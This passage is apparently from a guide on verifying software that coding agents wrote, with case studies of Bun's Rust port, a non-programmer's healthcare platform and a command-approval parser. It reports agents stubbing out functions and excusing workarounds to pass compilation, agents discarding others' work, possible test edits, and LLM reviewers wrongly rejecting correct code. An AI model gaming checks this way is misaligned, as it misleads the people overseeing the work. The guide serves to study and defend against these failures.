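| What are the parts, and which others does each one use? | "`refunds` uses `payments` and `permissions`. Only `payments` contacts the payment provider." | "The structure is clean and modular." |
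| Which requirement forced each main choice? | "Invoice numbers come from a database sequence because the accountant needs numbers without gaps." | "This follows best practice." |
| What is the best alternative you rejected, and why? | "Adding up the payments each time. That took 300 milliseconds for a customer with 10,000 payments." | "Other approaches scale less well." |
| Which rules must always hold, and where does the code enforce them? | "Refunds never exceed the payment. `create_refund` checks this before paying." | "The service validates data throughout." |
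| What load or change would break the design? | "The monthly report keeps every invoice in memory, so about 200,000 would exhaust the server." | "It should handle growth." |

Asking about requirements can reveal parts that nobody needs. Doernenburg's agent proposed an unnecessary cache, a store of recently used data, and couldn't explain why. It also wrote complicated code to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists in GitHub but not in GitLab, and pointing it to the documentation wasn't enough to correct it. Because an agent can defend a requirement that doesn't exist, the owner should ask where each requirement is written down.

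In a new session, the agent doesn't remember which alternatives it rejected earlier, so the owner should ask what the best alternative would be. The owner should also ask, for each rule that must always hold, for every place in the code that could break it. For example, `create_refund` may check the amount correctly while an import script writes refunds straight to the database, bypassing that check.

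If an answer is vague, the owner asks for a file, a number or an example. If the agent still can't give one, the owner records the design property they asked about as unverified.

### Turning answers into checks

Before running any check, the owner writes down each claim and the result that would refute it.

| Claim | What would refute it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only `payments` contacts the payment provider | Another file that uses the provider's library or web address | Search all the source code, then trace a refund |
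| Invoice numbers have no gaps | A missing number | In a copy, cancel an invoice halfway through saving it, then create another |
| Refunds never exceed the payment | Two refunds of 70 euros for one payment of 70 | Send both requests at the same moment |
| The credit note list makes a fixed number of database queries | Different counts for 10 and 100 rows | Count the queries in a trace |
| All tax rules are in one module | A new tax rate that requires changes to calculations elsewhere | Request the change in a copy |

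The invoice number claim may well fail. Many databases don't reuse a sequence number after a cancelled operation, so the agent could understand the requirement and still choose a mechanism that doesn't meet it.

An agent can write the checks, but the owner should read each command, because a search that covers only one folder could miss the file that refutes the claim. The record should also include the result and the version of the code, because a later change can make a true claim false. If the owner can't think of a result that would refute a claim, that claim shouldn't count in the design's favour.

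Suppose the agent says that the page listing credit notes makes a fixed number of database queries. The owner asks how many, and the agent answers two, one for the credit notes and one for the customers' names. The owner therefore predicts two queries for 10 rows and two for 100. For the test data, they give every credit note a different customer. The trace shows 11 queries for 10 rows and 101 for 100, which fits

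number of queries = 1 + number of rows.

The owner needs both measurements because an agent shown only the 11 queries could have replied that the number was fixed but that it had forgotten nine queries for settings and permissions. The measurement of 101 queries shows that the number isn't fixed.

The owner shows the agent both traces and asks which line sends the repeated query. The agent points to `credit_note.customer`, so this is the N+1 problem from the profiling section. After the repair, the owner measures again and gets two queries at both sizes. The agent probably made the false claim because the line looks harmless in the source, so the owner should also measure any other list that the agent described the same way.

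### Wording the questions

If a reviewer asks "Where does the service calculate tax?", the agent can answer that it does so in more than one place, whereas a reviewer who asks "Why is it good that all the tax rules are in one module?" has already assumed that they are.

Small differences in wording can change a model's verdict. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two older open models, could recognise signs of poor design. Changing only the wording of the prompt changed between 40% and 72% of their decisions. When the prompt described the code as having already passed an automated analysis, neither model found a single case of "feature envy", where code relies too much on data from another part of the program. The owner should therefore not mention that the tests pass or that another reviewer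 approved the code.

Blaming an agent can also distort its answer. Mao and colleagues found that false accusations led agents to damage correct work. It is safer to ask what happens when two refunds arrive together than to say that the refund code is broken. It is also safer to tell the agent not to edit anything while it answers.

The owner should also ask for the strongest case against the design, since the agent may leave out weaknesses that nobody asks about. But the agent can probably make a case against any design, and asking it to find and repair faults may make it too critical. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no,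 and 73.2% when it also had to explain and fix any faults. The share of buggy solutions it approved fell only from 2.4% to zero.

At those rates, if 5 of 100 functions were defective, the yes-or-no question would produce about 30 rejections and the longer prompt about 75. In each case, only 5 of the rejections would be justified.

The effect was smaller for some models. On the same tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. Mistral's small model rejected slightly less correct code when it had to explain its answer, but more when it also had to propose a fix. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

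Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by reason. About 48% were based on a supposed error in the program's logic, often without a testable example, and 14% on a requirement that the task didn't contain. The owner should therefore ask the agent to support each fault it reports with an input that shows the fault and the requirement that the result would break.

### Asking again in separate sessions

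Asking the agent the same question in several new sessions can reveal uncertainty. If one answer describes a single permission check for refunds and another describes two, the owner knows to look up the refund checks in the code. Agreement does not confirm an answer, because all the sessions may be making the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors matter when models judge which of two answers is better. Let n be the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors, where zero means that the errors are unrelated and one means that the judges always err together. The judges are then worth about

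n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For ten judges built from five open models, r was 0.206, so they were worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, r was 0.56, so these three judges from different companies were worth only 1.4. With a correlation that high, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.56, or 1.8.

This measure describes how much new information additional judges provide, not how often the majority is right. The three leading models were each right over 90% of the time, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of 11 models provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right slightly less often, at 91.5%. A good model's answer is still useful, but agreement from a second good model adds little information.

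*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or underlying architecture. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Asking another company's model therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

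Neither study tested one model on the same codebase in several sessions, where the errors may be even more alike. The model would also read the same misleading comments in every session. Even if five sessions produce the same answer, that only `payments` contacts the payment provider, the owner should still search the source code.

### Reviewers that start without the conversation

A fresh-context reviewer is a separate agent that sees the code but not the conversation or reasoning of the agent that wrote it. It should be less likely to accept that agent's assumptions, though the evidence for this is modest.

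In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions.

| Review | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% |
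| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Song first reported that the new session without the request did better than all the others. In a corrected version, he excluded one run because he couldn't verify its records, and only the advantage over a second review in the original session remained statistically significant. Language may also have affected that comparison, because the new sessions reviewed in English and the original ones in Korean. A new session is therefore better for a second review, but it may not be better than a single review in the original session. More than two-thirds of the new session's findings matched no planted error, though some may have been real errors.

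The reviewer of the invoicing service needs the code, a copy it can run, and the requirements in the owner's own words. Without the requirements, it can't determine whether a late fee should apply once or every month. The owner should withhold the author's conversation, its defence of the design and any earlier verdicts. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, agents sometimes trusted misleading code comments or descriptions of changes, so the owner can also withhold the change description and remove the comments from the copy.

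For each finding, the reviewer should give the file and line, the requirement that the code breaks, and a command that shows the failure. The reviewer might not run anything unless the owner asks, since Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns in that benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Jin and Chen suggest checking a finding by running the original code and the reviewer's proposed fix on the same tests. If the finding is that a zero-euro invoice crashes the service, but the original code handles that invoice correctly, the finding is wrong.

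Reviewers have also improved on the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's five highest-ranked comments caught 47.7% of the known bugs, while those of Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, caught 71.9%. Telling agents to explore more raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on two large private codebases, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Architectural faults are often not visible in the changed lines either, because seeing them requires knowledge of other parts of the system. People were also better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. The benchmark counts only the known bugs that reviewers catch, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the owner would have to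 investigate.

Checking those alarms can take longer than the review. AI gave Spatie's reviewer a catalogue of about 600 lines, and two days weren't enough to check it all. One finding was a real bug that could silently overwrite a reply while a user was still typing it. AI also reported an inconsistency because one variable began as `undefined` while 30 others began as `null`. The reviewer rejected that finding because a single exception isn't a pattern.

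Some faults go unnoticed no matter how many reviewers check the code. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou describes having several agents look for faults in each of his changes from different angles. He admits that they share a base model and therefore blind spots, and that he can't properly measure whether they catch more than he would. The agents also lack information his company never wrote down, such as why a customer left after an earlier version of a feature, so he still checks each change against that knowledge himself.

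### Inferring the task from the patch

RETRACE, a system by Li and colleagues (August 2026), infers a patch's purpose without access to the original request. It also uses a model to reconstruct the reasoning for a repair, given the task and the agent's exploration but not the patch. RETRACE then compares the inferred purpose with the real task and checks the patch against the reconstructed reasoning. If either check finds a mismatch, it gives the agent feedback on what to revise.

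If the owner asks for a single late fee and the patch adds one every month, a reviewer that has read the request may assume the code follows it. A model that sees only the patch is more likely to describe a monthly fee, which makes the mismatch with the request obvious.

As the previous section reported, RETRACE helped both models on SWE-bench Verified. Self-review with a similar amount of computing lowered the solve rate by 1.4 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 1.8 with MiniMax-2.5. Self-review did help with another agent, OpenHands. On 120 tasks, GPT-5 mini solved 45 without review, 64 after reviewing its own work and 68 with RETRACE, so self-review alone gave most of the gain. MiniMax-2.5 solved 75, 77 and 84, so self-review alone gave only a small part of the gain.

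The researchers also tested the parts separately on 120 tasks with the original agent. It solved 60 by itself, 68 with either reconstruction alone and 73 with the full system. According to the paper's counts, the full system solved seven tasks that neither reconstruction solved alone, but failed eight that at least one of them solved. The researchers ran each version only once, so the full system's five-task lead over either reconstruction could be chance. The same model wrote and checked each patch, so it could make the same mistake in both steps, even with the task hidden.

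To check the agent's map of the architecture, the owner can ask a new session that hasn't seen it to draw another from the source code, then investigate any differences.

### Testing the design directly

A program can map some dependencies more reliably than the agent can by reading the import statements, the lines in which one file names the others it uses. In the resulting dependency graph for the invoicing service, the owner can look for arrows that are missing from the agent's map, parts that depend on each other in a circle, and supposedly shared files that only one part uses.

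Spatie's reviewer had AI list every file that used each shared component, and several components were used by only one file. The imports all ran in the intended direction, but nobody had written that rule down, so an agent could easily break it in a later session. Some code was also in the wrong place even though the import directions were right. The folder for the workspace settings pages held 75 files, including code for billing and for editing workflows.

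Software can enforce such rules. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes how a developer at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, had agents rebuild an internal dashboard with almost no written guidance on code quality. The developer relied instead on sensors, checks that send their results back to the agent so that it can correct its work. One sensor used dependency-cruiser to enforce layers in the code. Services could use clients, the code that fetches data from other systems, but clients could not use services. Each error message explained the layers.

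The agent broke these rules a few times and corrected itself after seeing the messages. The developer also had to require the agent to put every new file in a known folder, because it could otherwise create a file that no rule covered.

A similar rule for the invoicing service could let only `payments` import the payment provider's library. But import rules don't detect every connection. If `refunds` and `payments` both change the stored total in the database, neither has to import the other, so the owner needs a text search or a trace to find the link.

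Counts of imports and calls were less useful to the Thoughtworks developer than the layer rules. Given only these counts, Claude Opus 4.7 criticised two heavily used files that the developer considered reasonable. One set up the other components, and the other defined the data exchanged between the web pages and the server. A review of the code itself identified their purpose and found more serious problems, including three nearly identical files for handling requests. Some login code was also in an unexpected place, where someone adding a new page might miss it. A second run found another problem, so repeating a review can reveal more faults, even though agreement between runs proves little.

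Fixing one problem could also create another. Limits on the length of files and functions led the agent to divide web components into smaller pieces, which passed long lists of values to one another. Some sensors let the agent make an exception or slightly raise a limit, and the developer found these exceptions a good place to start reading. The account covers one application and gives few counts, so it can't show how much the sensors improved the code. Its author also worries that passing such checks could create false confidence.

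Sometimes the clearest sign of a poor design is that a small change takes a lot of work. When the Thoughtworks developer changed how users choose a date range, the agent had to edit more than 40 files. The later review found that this was because the code repeated the same request details at every level.

To try this on the invoicing service, the owner picks a change that someone might request within a year, such as a reduced tax rate of 10% for books. If all the tax rules are in one module, as the agent claims, the change should affect about three files: the tax rules, their tests and the product form. The owner writes down this prediction and has a new session make the change in a copy of the code.

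Suppose the session edits 14 files. Three were expected, two contain edits that the task didn't need, and each of the other nine has its own tax calculation, which refutes the agent's claim. The owner doesn't count the two files with unneeded edits, because those edits reflect how the agent works rather than how the service is built.

A low file count can also mislead. The agent might copy the whole invoice calculation into one new file for books, which would make the next tax change harder. It might also update invoices and forget credit notes. The owner reads the change and tries a book on an invoice, a credit note and the monthly report before counting the files.

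The owner then repeats the test with a different kind of change, such as adding a purchase order number to invoices, because a service can keep its tax rules in one place and still have its invoice layout scattered across 20 files.

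## Three projects whose owners did not read all the code

The invoicing service is invented, so it can't show how well these checks work on real software, but three published accounts give some idea. In the first, agents translated a large program into another programming language. In the second, they built a platform for a healthcare practice whose owner had no software training. The third is about a parser that helps decide which commands an AI assistant may run. The owners of the first and third projects wrote their own accounts, so they chose which failures to report.

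### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and combines source files for release. By 2026 it contained 535,496 lines of code in the Zig programming language, not counting comments. Zig programmers release memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because its code released it too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

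In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used coding agents to translate the whole program in 11 days in May. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading it at the invoicing owner's pace of 300 lines an hour would take 3,364 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He and his employer therefore both benefit if the project looks like a success.

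Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a direct translation, with the same architecture, so that his team could still find their way around it. This meant the agents didn't have to design anything new. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

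He then read part of the result, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and read the agents' reviews to check whether they caught real differences between the two. He says only that he read "a lot of the code" and doesn't explain how he chose it, so nobody can calculate how much his reading proves about the rest.

#### What the tests and measurements showed

The strongest evidence came from tests that existed before the translation. They are in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests could check both versions. On Linux, the suite's 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 comparisons with expected results. In the two days after the suite first ran on the project's shared test machines, the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the change only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and after he had checked by hand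 that the tests were running and not being skipped.

He reports that no test was skipped or deleted, but editing a test can also make it easier to pass. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of altering some tests to suit the Rust version. Some of the edits may be innocent. One test expected an error after 25,000 levels of nesting in a settings file, because the old version ran out of working memory. The Rust version needed less memory and could read the file, so the test failed even though the program had improved. To settle the matter, someone would have to read the changes to the test files and compare each new expected result with what Bun is supposed to do.

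Sumner also measured memory use by having Bun combine the same 60-module project 2,000 times without restarting.

| Builds completed | Last Zig version (MB) | Rust version (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,914 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 3,506 | 586 |
| 1,500 | 5,097 | 608 |
| 2,000 | 6,745 | 609 |

Between 500 and 2,000 builds, the old version's memory use grew by about 3.2 MB per build. The new version's memory use grew by 83 MB in total, with 1 MB of that in the last 500 builds. Both versions would have passed a test that ran one build and checked its output.

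This improvement came partly from the translation and partly from leak repairs. The team extended a tool that detects leaks and repaired the ones it found. They had tried to fix the same problem in Zig, but because Zig lacks Rust's automatic cleanup, they weren't confident enough to merge the repair.

The gains in speed were much smaller. In five web server tests, the Rust version handled 2.8% to 4.8% more requests a second, and three common development tasks ran 2.2% to 4.7% faster. Sumner gives no margins of error, which matter for differences this small on a rented cloud machine. But all eight results favoured the new version, which would happen one time in 256 if the versions were equally fast and the tests independent. The tests probably weren't fully independent, since they ran on the same type of machine and perhaps the same one.

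Some evidence also comes from outside the project. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by searching the installed program for the names of Rust source files and finding 563. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, tested the new version against faults it had met in the old one. One fault was that after a paused application resumed, the old version treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. One of Prisma's engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same situations perfectly. Prisma then built a product on the Rust version, which gave the company a commercial interest in the result but also good reason to test those faults properly.

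#### What Sumner asked of the agents

Sumner had one agent write each change, at least two reviewer agents with fresh contexts look for reasons it would fail, and another agent apply their corrections. He had little reason to ask the agents to defend the architecture, because it came from the Zig version.

In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would release it later. Rust automatically released the block as soon as that part of the code finished, so the library would have used the block after its release and then released it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer noticed the problem before the change was merged.

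The agents also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced troublesome functions with stubs, and others left workarounds and justified them in long comments. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long excuse, on the principle that "the code is wrong — fix the code." He says the stubs and excuses stopped within a few hours.

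The rule works because the reviewer can send code back for a long justification alone, without judging whether it is convincing. But some workarounds are necessary, and an agent could obey the rule by writing shorter comments. Sumner doesn't report how often either happened.

When he found a problem like this, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. That makes sense when 64 agents may be repeating the same mistake. Early on, for example, after one agent put the others' unfinished work aside and another discarded changes, he banned the commands they had used.

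#### Two faults that the checks missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that checks a condition and stops the program if it is false. In Zig, the program always carries out whatever is inside the assertion. The agents translated it into a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler leaves out of release builds. This invented line shows the danger:

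```
debug_assert!(record_payment(invoice));
```

In a developer's build, this line records the payment and stops the program if that fails. The line does nothing in the version customers receive, so the payment isn't recorded.

Bun's assertion contained a call that added a file to a list of files to refresh in the browser after an edit. Release builds omitted that call, which broke automatic refreshing for some projects that used React, a library for building web pages. Someone comparing the Zig and Rust lines would have seen almost identical text, and tests on a developer's build could not have revealed the fault.

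The other regression came from a temporary number. Bun keeps long filenames in a list and puts any that don't fit into overflow blocks. The Zig version gave each block room for 2,048 names. An agent used 64 in the Rust version, with a comment describing the number as a stand-in until a later phase of the work. Nobody replaced it. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable blocks, so the limit fell from about 8.4 million names to

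8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. It also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from Zig, where the program tried to use one block too many. Rust stopped the program there, whereas the old version would have overwritten other memory on Linux and macOS.

A test with a few thousand filenames would pass whether the number was 64 or 2,048. Reading the code would have been an easier way to find this fault, because the comment marked the number as temporary. The invoicing service's owner can search for words such as "stand-in", "for now" and "until" in a few minutes.

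#### What the old tests did not specify

Techzine also reports that users had begun to find faults that the Zig version didn't have. A port can introduce them even if every test passes, because old code often depends on unwritten invariants. For instance, the Zig code relied on assertions running in every build, but no test needed to check this while Bun stayed in Zig.

Rust adds its own invariants. It generally requires that while one part of a program can change a value, no other part uses it. The compiler enforces this in ordinary code but can't fully do so in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for it. According to *2026 W20*, a digest of changes to Bun (kt3k, 2026), the team fixed a serious violation of this kind in the week of the merge while introducing Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for such errors.

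In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. Reading those at 300 lines an hour would take 90 hours, plus time to read some of the code around each block. That is a lot of work, but it is a far more realistic way to look for these hidden faults than reading everything.

Sumner's team also ran 11 rounds of automated security review after the merge and started fuzzing every parser. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. These checks could find faults the original suite missed, but fuzzing parsers wouldn't catch a missing browser refresh.

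#### After July 2026

The stable release took longer than Sumner had announced. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) wrote in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that 11 weeks had passed since the last stable release, the longest gap in years, and that Sumner's estimated cost of $165,000 didn't seem to include the machines that ran the tests. Between 9 and 27 July, the number of open pull requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475, about 67 a day. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The backlog suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could handle them, but neither it nor the delay proves that the translation was bad.

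The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) reports that web servers used 13% to 48% less memory at their peak than with Bun 1.3. But the team had also replaced one of Bun's memory allocators, the components that hand out memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Rust. In July, the test version for Linux was 70 MB, about 20% smaller than the last Zig version, but the released version was 77 MB, or 13% smaller.

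On 4 September, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for 202 issues and described 15 of the faults as regressions in 1.4.0. One made some web requests with time limits of four seconds or less fail before the limit. Another made a command for deleting a folder and its contents stop with an error. The list doesn't show which regressions came from the translation, and some probably came from the new features and updated components in the same release. Still, the 19 regressions known in July clearly weren't all that users would find.

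A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (2026) fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), released on 10 October, fixed another 166 issues. That total may include old bugs and small incompatibilities, so it doesn't measure how badly the translation went.

The project shows that agents can translate a large program well enough for many people to use it, if the owner knows the original and already has an extensive test suite. It doesn't show how many defects remain, and it offers little evidence about whether agents could have designed Bun, since people had already settled its architecture. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is a guess. Nobody translated Bun by hand, so there is no human version whose defects could be compared with the agents'.

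### A healthcare platform whose owner was not a programmer

The owner in Ferris and Bonilla's study had no formal training in software. She used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with tools for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. It also had functions that ordinary users rarely see, including access control and backups. The researchers interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

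She had no practical way to judge all of the source code by reading it, so she read the agents' proposals before they wrote any code, and approved or revised them. Later she read the reviewers' findings and decided which lessons the agents should store for future sessions. The agents had no access to the practice's real records, and no change went live without her approval.

Before approving a change, she tried it in staging, a private copy of the platform. This worked well for scheduling and other features whose results she could see. If an appointment appeared on the wrong day, she could tell without understanding the code. She probably judged such results better than a programmer from outside the practice could have.

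She also ran automated tests, but told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had the agents recreate particular failures and confirmed that the tests detected them, which is the idea behind mutation testing. When she found a real failure, she asked the agents to fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and, where it made sense, add a test.

A reviewer with fresh context checked each change, and she sometimes had such reviewers audit larger parts of the system. These reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. For difficult decisions, she sent the same question separately to models from several companies and asked each for a recommendation, its reasons and the risks. Ferris and Bonilla don't measure whether consulting other companies' models improved her decisions.

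To see what her checks had missed, the researchers compared them with three lists of common security weaknesses and the relevant US rules on protecting health records. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82.1%. That is impressive for someone without software training, but "covered" means only that a check addressed the subject, not that the platform was secure. The lists and rules are also public, so the models may have learned from them in training. If one of the 15 uncovered items concerned who could open patients' records, it might matter more than most of the 69 that were covered.

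#### Monitors that reported the wrong thing

The owner's worst problems came from the checks themselves. The backup monitors checked for steps in the process instead of a usable backup. A backup file can exist and have today's date but be empty. To know that a backup works, someone has to restore it to a separate copy of the system and open the records.

One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate using only the checks that returned a result, so checks that returned nothing disappeared from the total. Suppose the owner expects 50 checks, of which 44 pass, one fails and five return nothing. Such a report would show

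44 / 45 = 98%,

when she has evidence that only 44 of 50, or 88%, passed. If more of the failing checks crashed before reporting, the pass rate would go up.

The most serious incident came from a monitor that could act by itself. It misclassified a long-running but legitimate task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. Similarly, a monitor in the invoicing service might restart any report that takes longer than 30 minutes. A yearly report that needs 40 minutes would then never finish, and each restart would make it look more likely that the report was broken. The monitor could alert a person instead, or at least stop after one attempt.

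Ferris and Bonilla studied one owner and one platform, and had no similar project for comparison. They can't say whether her methods reduced the number of defects or whether the platform complied with health-privacy law. She had also created the checks she described, so she may have judged them favorably. But enough failures are confirmed in the records to show how monitoring can mislead an owner who can't inspect what is being monitored.

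### ShellSyntaxTree, a parser inside a security decision

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a parser called ShellSyntaxTree. It splits commands written for bash or PowerShell, two systems for controlling a computer by typing, into their parts. Stannard's AI assistant, Netclaw, uses the result to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. Netclaw has thousands of active installations.

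A small parsing error could be dangerous. Suppose a user has approved `git pull`, which downloads changes to a project, and the assistant proposes this invented command:

```
git pull; rm -rf invoices
```

The semicolon separates two commands, and the second deletes a folder. If the parser missed the semicolon, Netclaw might treat the whole line as an ordinary download and run it without the user's approval.

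Stannard says he rarely reviews the code, although his title says he doesn't read it. He reads the guide for developers who use the parser and checks whether the parser's output is convenient to work with. He writes the specifications, and the agents then work largely unattended. One run with OpenAI's Codex had lasted about two and a half days when he wrote.

His main evidence is a collection of thousands of commands, each paired with the result the parser should produce. For bash, he took real commands from Netclaw's logs and removed private details. He based the PowerShell commands on similar uses, so they are weaker evidence of what people and agents actually type. Whenever the parser changes, the whole collection runs again in under a minute.

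He then puts the new parser into a trial version of Netclaw and looks for commands that Netclaw should have stopped or should have recognised as approved. He adds any fault he finds to the collection. He gives the agents detailed goals, but he doesn't describe using separate reviewers or asking the agents to justify their design.

Stannard calls this verification because it aims to be exhaustive, though he acknowledges that nobody can test every possible command. If 3,000 new commands drawn at random from the logs all gave the right result, the parser could still misread about 0.1% of similar commands, by the rule of three. The existing collection supports an even weaker claim, because the agents have been changing the parser until it handles those commands correctly. The trial versions of Netclaw matter because they supply commands the agents haven't already worked on.

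Even a good random sample is a weak test for deliberate attacks, because someone trying to get a harmful command approved would look for unusual punctuation or nesting that rarely appears in the logs. Stannard could add commands written by people trying to fool the parser, or use a fuzzer to search for commands that bash and the parser divide differently. He doesn't say whether he does either.

The design limits what the parser has to get right. The parser doesn't determine whether a command is safe, and if a command depends on information the parser lacks, it reports that it can't analyse the command. That should make Netclaw more cautious, as long as the parser correctly identifies which commands are too complicated.

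Stannard says "We do see regressions; we do see new cases", and that a day or two of work is usually enough to find new patterns to fix. He gives no number or rate of wrong approvals, and no example of a harmful one. The lack of a reported disaster is only weak evidence of safety, because users would notice an unnecessary request for permission much more easily than a wrongly approved command.

The account shows that one experienced developer finds this way of working useful, but it can't show that the parser is secure. Stannard thinks most projects lack the narrow purpose, easy checks and quick feedback that make his approach possible. He advises people to read most model-written code, particularly in applications that, like the invoicing service, hold user data and connect to other systems.

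### Where the failures stayed hidden

People could repeatedly check Bun and ShellSyntaxTree against known right answers. Bun had its old tests and the Zig version, and ShellSyntaxTree had a collection of commands with expected results. The healthcare owner could do something similar by trying a page in staging. All three owners therefore had fairly good evidence about the results they could see.

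Their checks did worse when a failure left the visible result unchanged. An unusable backup doesn't affect today's appointments, and a wrongly approved command just seems convenient. In September, Bun 1.4.1 kept some data in memory for as long as an unrelated timer existed. The program still returned the right values, so a test of those values would have passed while memory use grew.

The owner of the invoicing service can use these cases to look for similar gaps.

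| Part of the service | What an ordinary check shows | A quiet failure | A better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice totals | They match the old billing system | A temporary limit drops lines from very large invoices | Compare an invoice ten times larger than any so far |
| Bank statement import | Last year's statements import correctly | A malformed statement credits the wrong customer | Try hostile statements the agent hasn't seen |
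| Backups | The backup task finished | The backup file is empty | Restore the backup and open an old invoice |

Owners have to think of a quiet failure before they can test for it, and knowing the system helps. Sumner had worked on Bun for five years, and Stannard had written a parser by hand before. The healthcare owner knew how her practice ran but had no comparable experience with backups, and she learned what her monitors should have checked after several of them misled her.

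## Deciding whether to accept the software

The owner of the invoicing service now has reading notes, test results, profiles and the agent's answers, and has to decide whether customers can use the service. The decision is easier to make one important claim at a time, because evidence that refunds work doesn't show that backups do.

For each claim, the owner has four options. They accept it if the remaining doubt is small enough for the intended use. They accept it with limits if they can restrict the service enough that the company could withstand a failure. They investigate further if a particular check could change their mind, and they write down that check and a deadline. They reject it if they have found a fault the company can't tolerate, or if the possible harm is grave and no practical check would settle the doubt.

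### The acceptance record

This invented record has one row for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see only their own invoices | The owner read all the permission code, searched all 3,000 functions for unrestricted queries and tried every route with the wrong account | A query written in a form the search doesn't recognise | Owner, with a security specialist | Accept |
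| Refunds never exceed payments | 3,000 random sequences and pairs of simultaneous requests kept to the rule | Late replies from the real payment provider | Head of finance | Accept with limits: staff approve refunds above 200 euros |
| Invoice totals follow the tax rules | Last year's invoices match the old billing system | Rules that changed this year, and errors in the old system | Accountant | Investigate: work out 40 of this year's invoices by hand by Friday |
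| Backups can be restored | A restored copy opened but had no credit notes | Whether older backups have the same gap | Owner | Reject |
| Pages stay fast for the largest customer | With 10,000 invoices and 20 users, every page took under a second | The load at the end of the month | Owner | Accept with limits: large customers join last |

The evidence includes the results of checking the agent's claims but not its defence of its design, because the agent would probably have defended a bad design too.

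The owner can't release the service to customers while the backup claim is rejected, because the company has to keep those records. If the rejected claim had been about importing bank statements, the owner could have turned off the import and released the rest.

Each decision belongs to someone who understands its consequences, so the accountant decides about tax. That person should also write down what they checked. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with 18 policy documents from seven providers. The providers' terms made users responsible for checking the output, but the researchers found no documented record that would show whether a user had done so. Claims that something is missing are easy to get wrong, and independent readers refuted five of the eight such claims in the study. The owner can still create a record of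 the check by asking the accountant to write "worked out 40 invoices by hand" instead of "approved".

A rejection also has to stop the release. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that can block work from an advisory review, where work can go ahead despite a rejection. The owner can test whether a rejection blocks a release by marking one claim as rejected and trying to release a harmless change.

### Why checks cannot simply be added up

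Suppose three checks each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

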